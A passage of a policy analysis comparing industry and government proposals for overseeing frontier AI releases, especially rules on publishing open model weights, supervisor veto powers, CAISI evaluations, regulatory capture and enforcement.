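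A supervisor with a real veto over policy would probably satisfy the courts that objected to the horseracing Authority. Google doesn't say whether its supervisor would have to approve a rule before it took effect or could only strike it down later. This matters because a threshold would be easiest to challenge if it blocked a release before any official had reviewed the threshold. Thomas requires approval first and lets the supervisor edit the rule.

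He sets deadlines for the industry body to respond when the supervisor asks for a rule, but none for the supervisor's own review. Approval has taken between two months and a year in other industries, so even a good draft written quickly could be approved after the four to seven months it takes open models to catch up. Applying the FTC's 60-day limit to the supervisor's review would fix most of this problem.

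The SEC, FERC and the FTC all supervise self-regulatory organizations under their own laws. Kahn overlooks FERC and the FTC in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with a clear legal mandate to hand powers to such organizations and supervise them. The SEC's existing powers concern securities, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could make an AI body's rules binding. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience as a supervisor but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

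He and OpenAI would both build on CAISI instead. It has the relevant expertise, but its leadership has been unstable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. In that position, CAISI might be able to run tests but would struggle to overrule a large developer.

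OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This is a reasonable protection against bureaucratic delay for a hosted model, since CAISI can finish the evaluation later and the developer can respond. It is the wrong default for weights, because a developer could release them unevaluated when CAISI was overworked, and nobody could undo the release. Lehane (2026) wrote in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that OpenAI wanted mandatory, capability-based national rules, but this doesn't by itself settle whether an agency could stop a release.

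Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the first day. His company Anthropic's framework only lists options. In one, an agency would review the developer's published reports and independent evaluations, and could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models, or restrict access to models already in use. The developer would publish its main report on a model at deployment, so if the weights were open, people might download them before the agency read the evidence. A ban on the developer's next model could still deter a company that depends on frequent releases.

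The Standards Authority wouldn't need anyone's approval, so it could act faster than a supervised body. But it would be vulnerable to antitrust claims, especially if its members agreed to keep open models off the market. As a partial solution that wouldn't require a new law, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. The body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. This would influence companies that sell to the government, but it might have little effect on a developer that gave its weights away.

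### How the timetables compare with AI progress

Hassabis proposes the most frequent revisions, with evaluations updated "perhaps quarterly to start" and saturated benchmarks replaced. Anthropic suggests reviewing coverage at least once a year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly updates and eightfold between yearly reviews. A yearly review may be enough for deciding which companies to regulate, but it would be much too slow for revising cut-offs.

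His 30-day review before release is also fast enough to be useful, but it is too short for all the testing needed to decide whether to release weights. A shared testing team would first have to fine-tune each open model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and several models might be waiting at once. The body could allow more time for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, since a few more weeks would do little harm compared with a mistaken release.

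The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three sets of rules that the Under Secretary would have to make, each within 180 days. They cover minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and when a changed model or framework needs new documents. That would be quick for a federal agency, but companies would then need more time to set or change their own thresholds, because the rules would govern how they write their frameworks.

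LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in House committees. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order frontier developers to suspend or restrict their work in an emergency. Such an order might stop a release quickly. But if the government had never published the level of danger that would prompt one, developers couldn't plan around it, and rivals would suspect favoritism.

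### A dangerous open model under each plan

Suppose a US developer wants to publish a model with an upper bound of 54 percent on the simulated company networks, above the 45 percent cut-off in the earlier example. Under the first phase of Google's plan, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published framework. If that framework set the limit at 60 percent, the developer could truthfully attest to this and publish the model. Compulsory audits against common standards might come later.

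During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a developer could decline to submit its model. Once review became compulsory, the model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. That would give the body power over companies and cloud providers, but it would stop the weights from spreading only if the rule counted posting them online as deployment.

Thomas addresses open weights most directly, but his proposal would regulate their use more than their publication. The supervisor would keep a registry of open models that had passed publicly funded tests. Only registered models could be deployed, and each deployer would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. He designed the registry mainly for foreign models, whose developers have no incentive to comply with US rules.

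A hospital or a bank would check such a registry, but the criminal gang in the example wouldn't. Thomas concedes that no scheme can stop a determined user from reaching a foreign model, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That argument is plausible for accidents and insecure products but weak for deliberate attacks, which are the main reason to withhold weights. A registry would therefore complement a rule against publication but couldn't replace it.

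Neither Thomas nor any of the companies names a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights private, possibly because the companies disagree. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that nearly every large AI company, including OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter supporting open models. Anthropic was the major exception, although Amodei agreed that such models widen access and strengthen competition. The founders of the Standards Authority would thus start with different public positions on any rule about withholding weights, which would make it contentious.

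### The Joint Commitment of September 29

The three founders of the Standards Authority signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and so did Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Meta and Nvidia publish open models, so the signatories include companies that a weights rule would restrict.

Public accounts of the commitment's four points, on independent audits and internal controls, describe no common capability threshold or procedure for adopting one. Londono sees the commitment leading toward a self-regulatory standard, but somebody would still have to write it. An auditor could confirm that two signatories had each followed their own policies even if one would publish a model that the other would withhold. The commitment could help a later body, because auditors who already had access to the companies could check how each developer had tested a model.

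### Capture, small developers and enforcement

The most common objection is that the industry would write rules to suit itself. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them, and that government must ultimately set the standards. Kahn cites FINRA, which labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms that litigate over securities, but the fact that FINRA labeled none still supports the objection.

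Thomas replies that careful design can limit capture. Besides requiring an independent majority, he would fund the body through a charge on companies that provide computing power, who would pass it on to their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its dues. He also argues that direct regulators face the same hazards, and that Congress doesn't in practice let civil servants earn the $1 million a year that leading AI engineers can. The point about pay is strong, because a supervisor without expert staff may accept whatever the industry sends it.

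The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* offers a different defense, based on competition among the bill's licensed private verifiers. A verifier with a reputation for slow or incompetent work would lose customers, and one that did biased work could lose its license. But developers might prefer a verifier that asked fewer questions. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, which seems a better safeguard than reputation alone.

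Smaller companies fear the opposite kind of capture, in which the rules are strict only for them. In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect. His complaint applies especially to a threshold for withholding weights, because Cohere publishes open models and wasn't among the three companies planning the Standards Authority.

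Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source representatives a place on the board. Thomas would include start-ups that train frontier models, so that they have a say, and argues that the cost of taking part is tiny next to the cost of frontier computing. Both proposals help, but neither protects a member that develops open models and loses every vote. Such a developer would need a right to force a retest or to appeal to someone outside the industry.

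Critics also doubt that a voluntary body could enforce anything. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a clear and precise roadmap to mandatory ones. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* makes a similar argument about the companies' offer to share standard-setting with governments. Kahn suggests that a voluntary start may be most likely to win over a White House that has repeatedly rejected licensing. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation, but he saw merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation.

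Thomas expects members to want enforcement, because each rule costs some companies more than others and somebody will always gain from holding a rival to it. Closed developers would have that incentive to enforce rules on releasing weights, so they would probably report an open rival quickly. A release would be easy to detect anyway, since the model would be public, but no penalty could retrieve it. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply, and a developer hoping to win millions of users with one release might make the same calculation. The body would therefore have to hold something of value before publication, such as a large deposit that the developer forfeits if it releases the weights without clearance.
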